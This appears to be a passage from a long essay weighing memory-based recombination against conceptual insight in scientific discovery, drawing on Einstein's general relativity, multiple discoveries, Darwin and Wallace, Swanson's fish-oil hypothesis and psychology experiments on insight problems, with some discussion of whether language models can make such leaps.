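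Einstein and Grossmann published a first version of general relativity in 1913, but its main equations were wrong. Grossmann had written down a measure of curvature very close to the right one, but they rejected it because they thought it wouldn't agree with Newton's theory where gravity is weak. They were mistaken, partly because Einstein expected the space around the Sun to be flat. He wrote complicated equations of his own instead and defended them for two years. In 1914 an astronomer went to the Crimea to measure the bending of starlight during an eclipse, but the First World War broke out and the Russians interned him. This was lucky for Einstein, because his theory at the time predicted only half the bending that his final theory does.

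In 1915 Einstein finally lost faith in these equations. One problem was Mercury. The point where its orbit comes closest to the Sun moves round by 43 seconds of arc a century more than Newton's theory could explain, and the 1913 theory accounted for only 18 of them. He also realised that the theory didn't make rotation relative, as he had wanted, and that his proof that no other equations were possible had failed. He went back to Riemann's curvature and sent the Prussian Academy a paper a week for four weeks in November. On 18 November he announced that the new theory explained Mercury's orbit, and a week later he had the final equations. In modern notation they are

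Rᵢₖ − ½ gᵢₖ R = −κ Tᵢₖ

On the left, *g* describes the distances and times between neighbouring points, and the two quantities written *R* measure how spacetime curves. On the right, *T* describes the energy, momentum and pressure of matter, and the constant κ fixes how much curvature they produce. The letters *i* and *k* each stand for any of the four dimensions, which gives ten different equations.

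Einstein later said that he reached general relativity by following a few simple principles. Norton thinks these principles could not have led him there by themselves, and points out that his 1913 theory contradicted one of them, the equivalence principle. One of Einstein's main aims was to extend the principle of relativity to accelerated motion, but many experts now doubt that general relativity does this in any interesting way. Like Kepler, he was following an idea that was very productive but partly wrong.

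### Was there anything for induction to work on?

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses this history to argue that language models can't make discoveries of this kind. The argument of Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, goes like this:

1. Induction improves a theory by reducing its errors, and Newton's theory of gravity had almost none.
2. Deduction draws conclusions from axioms, so it can't supply the axioms.
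3. Einstein must therefore have reached his axioms by abduction.
4. He did it by imagining what it would feel like to fall, or to stand in an accelerating box.
5. Language models have no bodily experience to imagine with, so they can't make the same jump.

The word "jump" comes from Einstein, who drew a diagram for a friend in which a curved line rises from experience to a set of axioms.

Zahavy's main target is a theory of discovery that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber put forward in 2008. On this theory, scientists try to compress what they have observed, meaning that they look for the shortest computer program that reproduces it. Roughly, they want to reduce this total:

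length of the theory + length of the data that the theory leaves unexplained

Kepler's third law lets you store only the planets' distances from the Sun and calculate their periods. Schmidhuber thinks the pleasure of discovery comes from watching the total amount you have to store shrink, and that the faster it shrinks, the greater the pleasure.

Zahavy replies that Newton's theory left so little unexplained that there was hardly any point in compressing it further. Astronomers thought Mercury's odd motion was due to an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan. Adding a planet is much simpler than giving the universe a new geometry. General relativity looks elegant now, but Einstein had to work through more complicated theories for years to reach it.

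Vulcan is an even better example than Zahavy suggests. Urbain Le Verrier, the astronomer who proposed it, had already used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict where to find Neptune. He was the world's leading expert, but when he saw irregularities in Mercury's orbit, he recognized the pattern from his earlier success and wrongly predicted another planet.

But Zahavy exaggerates how little Einstein had to go on. In December 1907 Einstein wrote to a friend that he hoped his work on gravity would explain Mercury's orbit, so he was thinking about the error in Newton's prediction almost from the start. The contradiction between Newton's instantaneous gravity and special relativity was also a kind of error, though one between two theories. Zahavy grants that an AI system could find such a contradiction, but argues that finding it is different from knowing how to fix it.

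The data also contained a striking pattern, the equality of the two kinds of mass. By Zahavy's figures, Newton confirmed it to one part in a thousand, and the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös later confirmed it to one part in a billion. Zahavy treats this as evidence of how well Newton's theory was doing, but the theory couldn't explain why the two masses were equal. Someone compressing the data would notice that Newton used two numbers for every object where one would do. But they could fix this by adding "the two masses are equal" to Newton's theory, and the result would still be much shorter than Einstein's theory. So the pattern gave Einstein something to think about, but compressing the data wouldn't have led him to curved spacetime.

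A supporter of compression could answer that general relativity shortens the description of physics as a whole. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) describes relativity as this kind of progress, though it classes relativity as a theory built on principles rather than data. This may explain why the finished theory is valuable, but Einstein couldn't have measured how much it would shorten the description before he had the theory.

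### Patterns among laws

In the 2008 essay *Einstein's Speed*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a different explanation of how Einstein managed with so little data. He argues that Einstein was still using induction, but on the laws of physics rather than on the movements of planets. Einstein had seen that other laws conserve energy and momentum, and that no one can use them to detect an absolute speed. He inferred what laws are generally like and used this to predict the next one. On this account he started with plenty of data, since each known law summed up thousands of experiments.

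This is probably the best defence of the memory view against Zahavy, since Einstein would have generalised from remembered laws instead of observations. It fits much of the history, including Einstein's use of conservation of energy and momentum to find his equations. But other physicists knew the same laws, and most concluded that Newton's theory needed only a small correction. Einstein also generalised too far when he expected all motion to be relative.

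Yudkowsky goes further and says that Einstein completed the whole chain of reasoning without any mistakes that would have required further experiments to correct. That is true only in the narrow sense that the evidence he needed already existed. Einstein made plenty of mistakes, and Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had measured long before, helped him see that his 1913 theory was wrong. If the eclipse expedition had succeeded, a new observation would have contradicted that theory. Yudkowsky does warn that we remember the people who guessed right from very little evidence and forget those who guessed wrong. For the same reason, we can't judge how reliable this kind of reasoning is from one success by Einstein.

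### Did Einstein need a body?

The weakest part of Zahavy's argument is the claim that the jump depends on bodily experience. Everybody knows roughly what falling feels like, so that experience can't explain why Einstein had the idea and others didn't. Norton makes a similar point about the theory that station clocks inspired special relativity, observing that everyone travelled on trains. It is also hard to find any bodily sensation in Einstein's new idea about time.

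Another objection is that a second route leads to the same equations. Balani and Panda describe a reply to Zahavy that cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who started from particle physics in the 1960s. Physicists explain electric forces by the exchange of particles called photons, and Feynman supposed that a particle called the graviton carries gravity in the same way. Gravity acts on all energy, including the energy of gravitons, so gravitons must attract one another. When Feynman corrected the theory for this, he arrived at Einstein's equations without imagining anyone in a falling box.

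Feynman's derivation shows that the equations don't depend on one particular thought experiment. But he knew which equations he was trying to reach, and he had a theory of particles that didn't exist in 1915, so his success doesn't show that anyone would have found general relativity this way without Einstein.

In *Abduction Without a Body*, Farmer (2026) accepts that imagining bodily experience is one way to make such a jump, but not the only way. Farmer argues that what matters is finding a representation that makes a hidden relationship visible, as a contour map makes it easy to see which side of a hill is steepest. On this view, some abductions involve proposing that two things people had treated as different are the same. Balani and Panda suggest that the equivalence principle may be an example, since Einstein proposed that inertial and gravitational mass are the same quantity. On this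 reading, the box was useful because it helped him see the match, and a diagram might have worked just as well.

Farmer's evidence is a single episode from July 2026. The language model Claude Fable 5 looked at a diagram from a theory of gravitational waves and proposed that its mathematics was equivalent to that of a method for mapping dark matter. Farmer reports that the mathematics matched, but only after checks within the same project. He concedes that he had told the model to search for similar-looking images, and that the diagram contained equations that might have helped it.

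Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) tested part of the jump more systematically in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, using small mathematical puzzles whose rules exclude the most natural answer. Three models gave the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials. But the models were given the rules, while Einstein had to work out for himself that simultaneity is relative.

### Recall, search, analogy and new concepts

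Einstein's discoveries took about 20 years from the first thoughts of his teens, and different steps look like different kinds of thinking.

| Step | What it looks like | What Einstein could draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Trying an emission theory of light | Analogy, then search | Thrown objects and Maxwell's theory |
| Treating local time as time | New concept (disputed) | Lorentz's formula, Poincaré's clocks, Hume and Mach |
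| Identifying acceleration with gravity | Analogy or new concept (disputed) | The fact that all bodies fall alike |
| Predicting that gravity bends light | Deduction | The equivalence principle |
| Finding the mathematics of curvature | Recall, with the help of a library | Riemann's work and Grossmann's training |
| Treating gravity as curved spacetime | Analogy or new concept (disputed) | Minkowski's spacetime and motion on curved surfaces |
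| Finding the final equations | Search | Newton's theory, conservation laws and Mercury's orbit |

The equivalence principle is hard to classify, but insight seems to explain it better than memory does. Someone who favours memory will say that Einstein noticed a likeness between two familiar situations, being pressed to the floor of an accelerating vehicle and standing on the ground. But that likeness alone doesn't imply that gravity bends light. Those who favour insight will say that the likeness had been familiar for centuries, and that Einstein's contribution was to treat it as an identity that also holds for light and clocks.

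The memory view has a stronger case for curved spacetime than the finished theory suggests. Riemann had developed the geometry of curved spaces, Minkowski had joined space and time into four dimensions, and classical mechanics already described how a particle moves on a curved surface. Einstein's achievement was extraordinary, but it looks a lot like a recombination of these existing ideas.

The change to time is the hardest step for the memory view to explain. Poincaré had the formula, the principle of relativity and the clocks set by light signals, and he was one of the best mathematicians alive, yet he kept the idea of a true time. He resembles the students who had memorised the fortress story and didn't use it on the tumour, except that nobody could give him a hint. A defender of the memory view can point to the magnet and the wire as one more precedent. Einstein had already decided that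 an electric field can exist for one observer and not for another, so he may have reached the relativity of simultaneity by treating time the same way. But physicists had known about magnets and wires since the 1830s, and most of them saw the matching currents as only a curiosity.

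## Do Darwin and simultaneous discoveries show that ideas come from a shared stock of knowledge?

If scientists make discoveries by recombining what they already know, people who know the same things should often make the same discovery, and sometimes they do. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Supporters of the memory view can argue that anyone with the right knowledge could have found these ideas, just as Einstein found much of relativity in the work of Lorentz and Poincaré. The argument depends on how often simultaneous discoveries happen and whether the discoveries are the same.

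### Counting multiple discoveries

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Ogburn thought inventions depend heavily on what a culture already has. Once people had boats and steam engines, for example, somebody was very likely to build a steamboat.

The sociologist Robert Merton later collected more than 260 cases of simultaneous discovery. In a 1961 paper that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, still found a place for genius. He argued that other people would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken many of them. He also admitted that historians know who made a discovery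 but usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem and failed.

Many entries on the 1922 list group together discoveries that were not quite the same. Ogburn and Thomas credited both Joseph Priestley and Carl Scheele with discovering oxygen. Both men produced the gas independently, but neither had the modern concept of it. They thought that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, whereas Antoine Lavoisier recognised that burning things combine with oxygen. The list also names five discoverers of the conservation of energy. Thomas Kuhn argued in 1959 that the papers of the people usually credited with this discovery have only fragments in common, and look like one discovery mainly in hindsight.

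A list of examples also can't show how common multiple discoveries are, as the economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, which reviews studies that tried to measure this. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 per cent said someone else had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. But only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened on their current project, from which Clancy estimates a risk of about 2.5 per cent per project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a shared database before publication, more than one team independently worked out the structure of 2.9 per cent of proteins.

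The rate is much higher for famous inventions. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), the writer Brian Potter examined about 190 important inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them, more than one person had tried to make the invention or described a plausible way to do it. For 72, more than one had succeeded or come close.

Clancy explains such differences by arguing that important problems attract more people. If there is a 3 per cent chance each year that somebody else will publish an idea, the chance that nobody will have done so after 20 years is 54 per cent. If the annual chance is 10 per cent, that falls to 12 per cent. So somebody else would probably have made the great discoveries if their discoverers had not, but that may not be true of most ordinary ones.

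### How many would happen by chance?

Some multiple discoveries would occur even if every scientist were groping in the dark. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. There is one hand per apple on average, but some apples get several hands and others none. The share of apples that get exactly *k* hands is about

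1 ÷ (e × k!)

where *e* is about 2.718. Price compared the result with Merton's collection.

| Hands on the apple, or discoverers | Expected among 1,000 apples | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | unknown |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |

The number of apples is arbitrary, so the test is how quickly the numbers fall from one row to the next. The predicted and actual numbers match well on this, except for discoveries with five or more discoverers. Chance would produce about four of these, but Merton counted more than a dozen.

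In Price's model, more than a third of the apples, which stand for discoveries, go unpicked. Hardly any would if a discovery became inevitable as soon as the necessary knowledge existed. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who has studied the same statistics, concludes that multiple discoveries are no evidence that society makes discoveries inevitable (*Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?*, 2018). This doesn't count against recombination, and Simonton himself thinks that discoveries come mainly from chance combinations of ideas. On his account, knowing the necessary ideas gives a scientist a chance of combining them into a discovery, and occasionally two people make the same one.

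### What Darwin and Wallace had in common

The most famous case is the theory of natural selection. Living things vary, and more are born than can survive. Those with helpful variations are more likely to survive and pass them on, so over many generations a species can change into a new one.

Charles Darwin had been working on the theory of natural selection for about twenty years when, in June 1858, he received an essay that set out much the same idea. It came from Alfred Russel Wallace, a collector in what is now Indonesia. "I never saw a more striking coincidence," Darwin wrote to the geologist Charles Lyell. Two weeks later Lyell and the botanist Joseph Hooker had both men's work read to the Linnean Society in London.

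Darwin and Wallace had a lot of knowledge in common.

| | Darwin | Wallace |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Malthus on population | Read in 1838 | Read in the 1840s, recalled in 1858 |
| Lyell's *Principles of Geology* | Read on the voyage of the *Beagle* | Discussed in his notebook in the 1850s |
| Island species | Galápagos, 1835 | Malay Archipelago, from 1854 |
| Collecting | Beetles as a student, then plants, animals and fossils | Beetles, then birds and insects that he sold for a living |
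| Belief that species change | From about 1837 | From about 1845 |

Lyell argued that small changes can reshape the Earth if they continue for long enough. Island species suggested that related forms had spread from a common source and then diverged. Malthus argued that population tends to outgrow the food supply. He calculated that a human population doubling every 25 years would reach 256 times its original size in two centuries, while a food supply that grew by its original amount every 25 years would reach only nine times.

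Wallace had also read Darwin's account of the *Beagle* voyage, so their work was not completely independent. Their theories also differed. Darwin compared nature to a farmer who chooses which animals to breed, while Wallace argued in his essay that we can learn little about wild animals from domestic ones. Still, the similarities in this table are hard to dismiss as pure coincidence.

### What Darwin's notebooks show

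The psychologist Howard Gruber analysed Darwin's notebooks in *Darwin on Man* (1974) and found that Darwin's theory developed more slowly than his autobiography suggests. In the autobiography, Darwin recalled that he happened to read Malthus "for amusement" and "at last got a theory by which to work", which sounds like a sudden insight.

Darwin opened his first notebook on the origin of species in July 1837. In his first theory, simple living particles keep arising from lifeless matter and develop into higher forms, each with a limited lifespan. While working out its consequences, he drew a branching tree of species. He soon abandoned the particles but kept the tree. He also considered whether habits could become hereditary, and collected facts from animal breeders.

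When Darwin read Malthus in September 1838, he already knew that plants and animals produce more young than can survive, because Lyell and others had written about it. He compared the pressure of population to a hundred thousand wedges forcing living things into the gaps in nature. But Gruber noticed that Darwin didn't treat this as a great breakthrough at the time. The next day he was writing about the sexual curiosity of monkeys, and he took about two more months to state the theory's main principles concisely.

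Gruber concluded that Darwin's thinking changed through many small insights over a long period. This counts against the view that a new concept has to arrive in a flash. But it doesn't show that Darwin managed without conceptual insight, which requires forming a new concept, however long that takes. It does make the insight harder to locate, since no single page of the notebooks contains all of it.

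### Why others missed it

Many people had read the same books as Darwin. Lyell described the struggle for existence in 1832, but he used it to explain why species die out. In 1835 the zoologist Edward Blyth argued that the struggle removes unusual individuals and so keeps a species as it is. The biologist Thomas Huxley thought "How extremely stupid not to have thought of that!" when he learned of Darwin's theory.

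Blyth is the most telling example because he knew about variation, inheritance and the struggle for existence, but drew almost the opposite conclusion from Darwin and Wallace. He thought of a species as a fixed type and of variations as departures from it, whereas they came to see a species as a population of differing individuals, with no fixed type to return to. The biologist Ernst Mayr called their view "population thinking" and considered it one of Darwin's most important new ideas. If Mayr was right, Darwin and Wallace needed a new concept of species as well as the facts they shared with Blyth.

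Henry Walter Bates went to the Amazon with Wallace in 1848, partly to investigate where species come from, and collected insects there for eleven years without finding the answer. He had pinned hundreds of beetles of one species, so he knew how much they differ. His failure is some evidence against an explanation that a supporter of the memory view might give, that Darwin and Wallace had simply seen more variation than other people. It suggests that even a very similar stock of experience wasn't enough, although one man's failure doesn't prove much, especially if luck matters as much as Simonton thinks.

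It may not have been necessary either. In 1831 a Scottish fruit grower, Patrick Matthew, described natural selection in a book about growing timber for warships. He knew a lot about trees but had never studied the animals of the Galápagos. Hardly anyone noticed his idea until he wrote to a magazine in 1860 to complain that Darwin had received the credit.

### Fish oil and cold fingers

Darwin's case is hard to settle because nobody can list everything he knew. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, made a discovery whose ingredients anyone could look up in a library. It concerned Raynaud's disease, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. His reasoning went like this:

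1. Medical researchers had found that many people with Raynaud's have unusually thick blood, platelets that clump together easily, and blood vessels that narrow too readily.
2. Other researchers had found that fish oil makes blood thinner, makes platelets less likely to clump, and makes blood vessels less likely to narrow.
3. So fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

The two groups of researchers didn't cite each other, and Swanson found no sign that anyone had combined their results. He called this "undiscovered public knowledge". He was drawing on Popper, who thought that published theories have consequences nobody has noticed yet.

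Researchers at Albany Medical College then randomly assigned 32 patients to take capsules of fish oil or olive oil (*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, 1989). Among patients whose Raynaud's wasn't caused by another disease, five of the 11 who took fish oil no longer had an attack when the researchers exposed them to cold, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Fish oil didn't help patients whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease. Swanson took the trial as support for his method. The result is encouraging, but the groups were so small that luck could explain the difference.

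Whether or not fish oil works, Swanson's hypothesis was new, reasonable and worth testing, and he reached it by connecting stored facts. This is the clearest case of such a discovery, because all the facts were in print but no one had published the connection. It is strong evidence against the idea that every discovery needs a new concept. A larger memory would also have helped directly, since a doctor who remembered both sets of papers would have had a good chance of seeing the link.

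But Swanson didn't have to change what anyone meant by "fish oil" or "Raynaud's disease". Connecting Malthus to the origin of species was harder, because the connection made sense only to someone who had stopped thinking of species as fixed types. Swanson also had to decide which connection was worth pursuing. If a food has 20 known effects and each is relevant to 50 diseases, there are up to 1,000 hypotheses, and most will be useless. Swanson's choice was fairly easy because the three matching effects all supported the same conclusion.

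### Unusual combinations in 17.9 million papers

One clever hypothesis can't show how scientists usually work. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, looked for recombination in 17.9 million research papers from every field. They took each pair of works in a paper's list of references and noted which journals the two came from. Then they compared how often each pair of journals occurred together with how often it would occur if they shuffled the citations at random:

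score = (actual count − average count after shuffling) ÷ standard deviation after shuffling

A positive score means the pair is more common than chance would predict, and a negative score means it is rarer. In 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

Uzzi and colleagues called a paper highly conventional if its median score was in the top half of all papers. They called it novel if the score a tenth of the way up from its most unusual pair was below zero. A "hit" was a paper in the top 5 per cent for citations in its first eight years. For papers from the 1990s, the results were:

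| Most references | Some unusual pairs? | Hits per 100 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional | Yes | 9.11 |
| Highly conventional | No | 5.82 |
| Less conventional | Yes | 5.33 |
| Less conventional | No | 2.05 |

Only about 7 per cent of papers were in the most successful group. The same pattern appeared in most fields and in earlier decades. Teams of three or more were 37.7 per cent more likely than single authors to include unusual pairs, perhaps because their members had read different things.

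These results are roughly what the weak memory view predicts. Successful scientists mostly work with familiar material and add something from elsewhere, as Darwin did when he applied an economist's argument to animals. But even in the best group, fewer than 10 papers in 100 were hits, so an unusual combination does not make success likely.

Citations are also a poor measure of insight. Scientists may cite a paper because it describes a useful laboratory method. An eight-year count of citations can also miss a new concept that takes longer to catch on. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900.

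Scientists choose references partly to persuade readers, and their choices may make an idea look more conventional than it was. Uzzi and colleagues mention that Newton presented his theory of gravity using traditional geometry rather than his new calculus, and that Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with the familiar subject of animal breeding. A pair of journals is also a very rough stand-in for a pair of ideas. A physicist who gives an old word a new meaning may cite only physics journals, which would make the paper look entirely conventional. Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity couldn't be scored at all because it has no references.

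## What happens in the mind when someone has an insight?

Published papers rarely show how an idea arose, so supporters of the insight view often turn to scientists' accounts of their moments of discovery. Poincaré gave one of the best-known accounts in 1908. Around 1880, he took a break from studying a new class of functions to join a geological excursion. As he put his foot on the step of an omnibus, he realised that the transformations he had used to define the functions were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. He said that nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have prepared him for this, and that he felt certain of it before he had checked it.

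The German chemist August Kekulé told a similar story at a celebration in his honour in 1890. Decades earlier, he had dozed off by the fire and dreamed of atoms twisting like snakes, until one snake seized its own tail. He said this gave him the idea that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, which he published in 1865.

Both men were describing events from more than 20 years earlier, and Kekulé was entertaining an audience. Some historians doubt that he had the dream. The Austrian chemist Josef Loschmidt had drawn benzene with a large circle in an 1861 book that Kekulé knew about, so Kekulé may have had a precedent that he left out of the story.

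Even honest people often don't know what prompted an idea. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two strings from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach both at once, and asked people to tie them together. One solution is to tie pliers to one string and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier brushed against a string as if by accident and set it swaying. Many then suddenly found the pendulum solution but said they hadn't noticed the hint. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) describe this result along with later experiments in which researchers flashed hints too briefly for people to notice, which in some cases led to a fivefold improvement. So Poincaré's account is decent evidence of how his insight felt, but he could easily have been wrong about what led to it.

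### The candle and the box

Psychologists can learn more by causing insights in a laboratory and varying the conditions. Another of Duncker's puzzles is to fix candles to a door using things on a table, including tacks, matches and small boxes. The solution is to tack the boxes to the door and stand the candles on them. All seven people Duncker tested with empty boxes solved the puzzle, but only three out of seven did when the boxes held the candles, tacks and matches. When Robert Adamson repeated the experiment with 57 students in 1952, 86 per cent solved it with empty boxes, compared with 41 per cent with full ones.

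Everybody in these experiments knew that a box can support a small object. Seeing the boxes full seems to have made people think of them as containers, which Duncker called functional fixedness. Tim German and Margaret Defeyter found in 2000 that five-year-olds didn't have this problem in a similar task, but six- and seven-year-olds did. The older children presumably knew more about what boxes are for, and this knowledge hindered them, much as practice hindered people with the water-jug puzzles. A defender of the memory view can say that the full box cued the wrong memory.

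### Does the answer really come suddenly?

Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, tested whether people feel themselves getting closer to an insight. Students worked on algebra exercises and puzzles. In one puzzle, water lilies on a lake doubled in area every day and covered it completely on day 60, and students had to find the day when the lake was half covered (day 59). They had up to four minutes for each problem. Every 15 seconds, they marked a point on a line from "cold" to "hot" to show how close they felt to the solution.

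In the 39 students with usable ratings, warmth rose gradually during the last minute before they solved an algebra problem. On the insight puzzles, it stayed fairly low and then jumped when they found the answer. This difference was only a tendency, with an average score of 0.35 on a scale where 0 means no difference between the two kinds of problem and 1 means that algebra always felt more gradual.

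Students also overestimated how well they would do on the insight puzzles, expecting to solve 59 per cent and solving 34 per cent. They were overconfident about algebra too, but could partly predict which exercises they would solve. Their predictions about which insight puzzles they would solve were little better than chance. Metcalfe had earlier found that people who can't remember the answer to a trivia question are fairly good at judging whether it will come back to them. If solving an insight puzzle were just like remembering a fact, people should have been able to predict their success on the puzzles similarly well.

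But recall can be sudden too, as when a forgotten name pops into your head. The difference may be that someone trying to remember a name knows what they're looking for, while someone stuck on a puzzle doesn't know which memory would help. Metcalfe and Wiebe proposed defining insight by a sudden jump in warmth. That gives psychologists a convenient measure, but it defines insight by how a solution feels and leaves open how the solver found it. Ormerod and Ross, in *Modelling Insight as a Creative Domain*, complain that researchers have lately paid too much attention to these feelings and too little to how people solve problems.

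### Ohlsson's theory of representational change

The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson has the most detailed theory of how people get past an impasse. It goes like this:

1. Past experience gives the solver a first representation of the problem, which determines what knowledge comes to mind and which solutions they consider.
2. If none of those solutions works, the solver runs out of ideas and reaches an impasse.
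3. Continued failure leads the solver, without deciding to, to relax a constraint (an assumption about what counts as a solution) or to break up a chunk.
4. The new representation activates different knowledge in long-term memory. If the solution is now only a step or two away, the solver finishes quickly and it feels like a flash.

For example, someone facing a locked door normally assumes that they shouldn't damage it, so they look for a key. In a fire they may drop this assumption and look for an axe instead.

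In *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving* (1999), Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues tested the theory with false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks. The solver has to make each equation true by moving one stick. School arithmetic teaches people that they can't change a number at will, or a plus sign, and that an equation should report the result of a calculation. Knoblich and colleagues predicted that the more of the equation an assumption governs, the harder people would find it to drop. They also predicted that people would find X, whose separate sticks mean nothing, harder to break up than VII, which consists of smaller numerals.

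Twenty students in Hamburg tried two rounds of these problems, with a limit of five minutes on each. The table gives an example of each type and the median times.

| Problem | Solution | What the solver has to do | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | Change a number | 40 s | 33 s |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | Break up the X | 140 s | 42 s |
| I = II + II | I = III − II | Change a plus sign | 155 s | 38 s |
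| III = III + III | III = III = III | Accept an equation with no calculation | 300 s (the limit) | 10 s |

The order of difficulty was as predicted, and it was the same in a second experiment with 38 people. *Resolving Impasses in Problem Solving* reports that people's eye movements during such problems also fit the theory. Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich used problems that take two moves and found that difficulty depended mainly on how much the solver had to change the representation, and very little on how useful ordinary rules of thumb were.

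The large improvement in the second round is less impressive because the experimenters told students the answer to any problem they failed. At least half had failed the problem that involved no calculation, so many of them may simply have remembered the trick ten minutes later.

A recent experiment avoids this problem. *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving* (Nasvytis and Fan, 2026) reports on 189 people who thought aloud while solving five matchstick problems and weren't shown the answers when they failed. The easiest and hardest types were the same as in 1999. People solved 81 per cent of the easiest type, which only required moving a stick between loosely grouped numerals, and 19 per cent of the hardest, which had no calculation in the answer.

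Some people got five problems that all needed the same trick, and their estimated chance of success rose from 32 per cent on the first problem to 75 per cent on the fifth. The others got problems that each needed a different trick, and their estimated chance stayed between 32 and 39 per cent. After their first success, people in the same-trick group also became more likely to remark on what type of problem it was. So they learned something from their insights, but it was quite specific, because dropping one assumption about arithmetic didn't make people noticeably better at dropping others.

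A defender of the memory view can say that people in the same-trick group had learned a pattern and were now recognising it. That seems right for the later problems, but it doesn't explain how they solved the first one, when they had not yet learned the pattern. Ohlsson's theory does explain this, although memory plays a large part in it. The solver has to represent the problem in a new way, which helps mainly by bringing to mind knowledge they already had.

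### Weisberg and the nine dots

Robert Weisberg, a psychologist at Temple University, has argued for decades that insight involves no special process, even if the result looks like a leap. On his account, people remember what they know about similar problems, try it, learn from what goes wrong and search again. Someone doing the candle problem might find that tacks won't go through the candle, decide that the candle needs a shelf, and look round the table for something flat.

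Weisberg's best-known evidence comes from a puzzle in which the solver has to draw four straight lines through nine dots, arranged in a three-by-three square, without lifting the pen. Usually fewer than 5 per cent of people succeed in ten minutes. The solution requires lines that run past the edge of the square, and the traditional explanation for people's failure was that they see the dots as a box and feel they must stay inside it. If so, they should solve the puzzle easily once they know they can leave the square. In 1981 Weisberg and Joseph Alba told people that they would have to draw outside the square. People did so, but most still couldn't find the answer.

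This result refutes the idea that a single false assumption makes the puzzle hard, but it is weaker evidence against insight in general. The psychologists Robert Sternberg and Janet Davidson replied that solving a puzzle may take more than the insight, so removing one obstacle won't always be enough. A solver who draws outside the square still has to find the right lines among many possible ones. The instruction may also have failed to change how people saw the dots, just as you can know that two lines in an optical illusion are equal and still see one as longer.

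Ormerod, MacGregor and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual recoding of new ideas during and after solution*, describe an earlier study in which 16 of 40 people who said they had solved the nine-dot problem before couldn't solve it again in two attempts of 30 seconds each. Thirteen of those 16 drew lines outside the square, so they probably remembered this insight but not how to use it.

Ormerod and colleagues think that people get new ideas from their own failed attempts. For example, if two attempts differ in the angle between the lines, the solver may notice that they can vary the angle. To test this, the researchers gave 136 people either the usual puzzle or a version that allows only three lines, which have to be very long and cross the dots slightly off centre. They expected people given the three-line version, although it looks harder, to see sooner that their first ideas wouldn't work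 and start looking for others. Thirty-five per cent solved it, compared with 12 per cent for the usual version. Of the people who tried the three-line version and then saw its solution, 42 per cent went on to solve the usual one.

That last figure may partly reflect memory of the long lines they had just seen, and nobody observed people comparing their attempts. But if Ormerod and colleagues are right, people do learn from failure, as Weisberg argues, and some of what they learn is a new way of representing the problem, so the two accounts conflict less than their supporters suggest.

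Another test is to ask people to think aloud. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks found in 1993 that this made people worse at insight problems, as you'd expect if the crucial steps are unconscious. However, in 2004 Jessica Fleck and Weisberg found no such effect with the candle problem.

### When the right memory goes unused

Gick and Holyoak's experiments with the fortress story are the best test of how a stored case can help someone solve a problem, because the researchers knew exactly what they had given people to remember. The table lists their main results for the tumour problem.

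| What students had to work with | Hint to use it? | Gave the split-ray solution |
|---|---|---|
| No story | – | 4 of 50 |
| The fortress story to look back at | Yes | 76% of 47 |
| A story with the same troop movements, but for a parade | Yes | 49% of 45 |
| The fortress story, memorised with two others | No | 3 of 15 |
| The fortress story, memorised with two others | Yes | 11 of 12 |
| The fortress story, memorised alone | No | 7 of 17 |
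| The fortress story, memorised after a first try at the tumour problem | No | 7 of 20 |

In the three groups that memorised the fortress story and got no hint, 17 of 52 students (about a third) solved the problem. The textbook chapter *Problem-Solving by Analogy* combines these experiments with a 1983 follow-up and gives rounded solution rates of 10 per cent without the story, 30 per cent with it, and 75 to 92 per cent with the story and a hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that the hint helped.

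Gick and Holyoak found that students who worked on the tumour problem for ten minutes before reading the fortress story were no more likely to notice the connection than those who read the story first. This is at odds with legends about discovery, in which a person who has been struggling with a problem spots the answer when they stumble across it. Taking a break didn't help either, although only ten students were tested this way.

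In another experiment, students tried to solve the general's problem themselves, and 22 of the 45 suggested sending small groups down different roads. Only nine of those 22 then suggested the same idea for the rays, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the earlier problem. So people can fail to apply a solution they invented a few minutes before.

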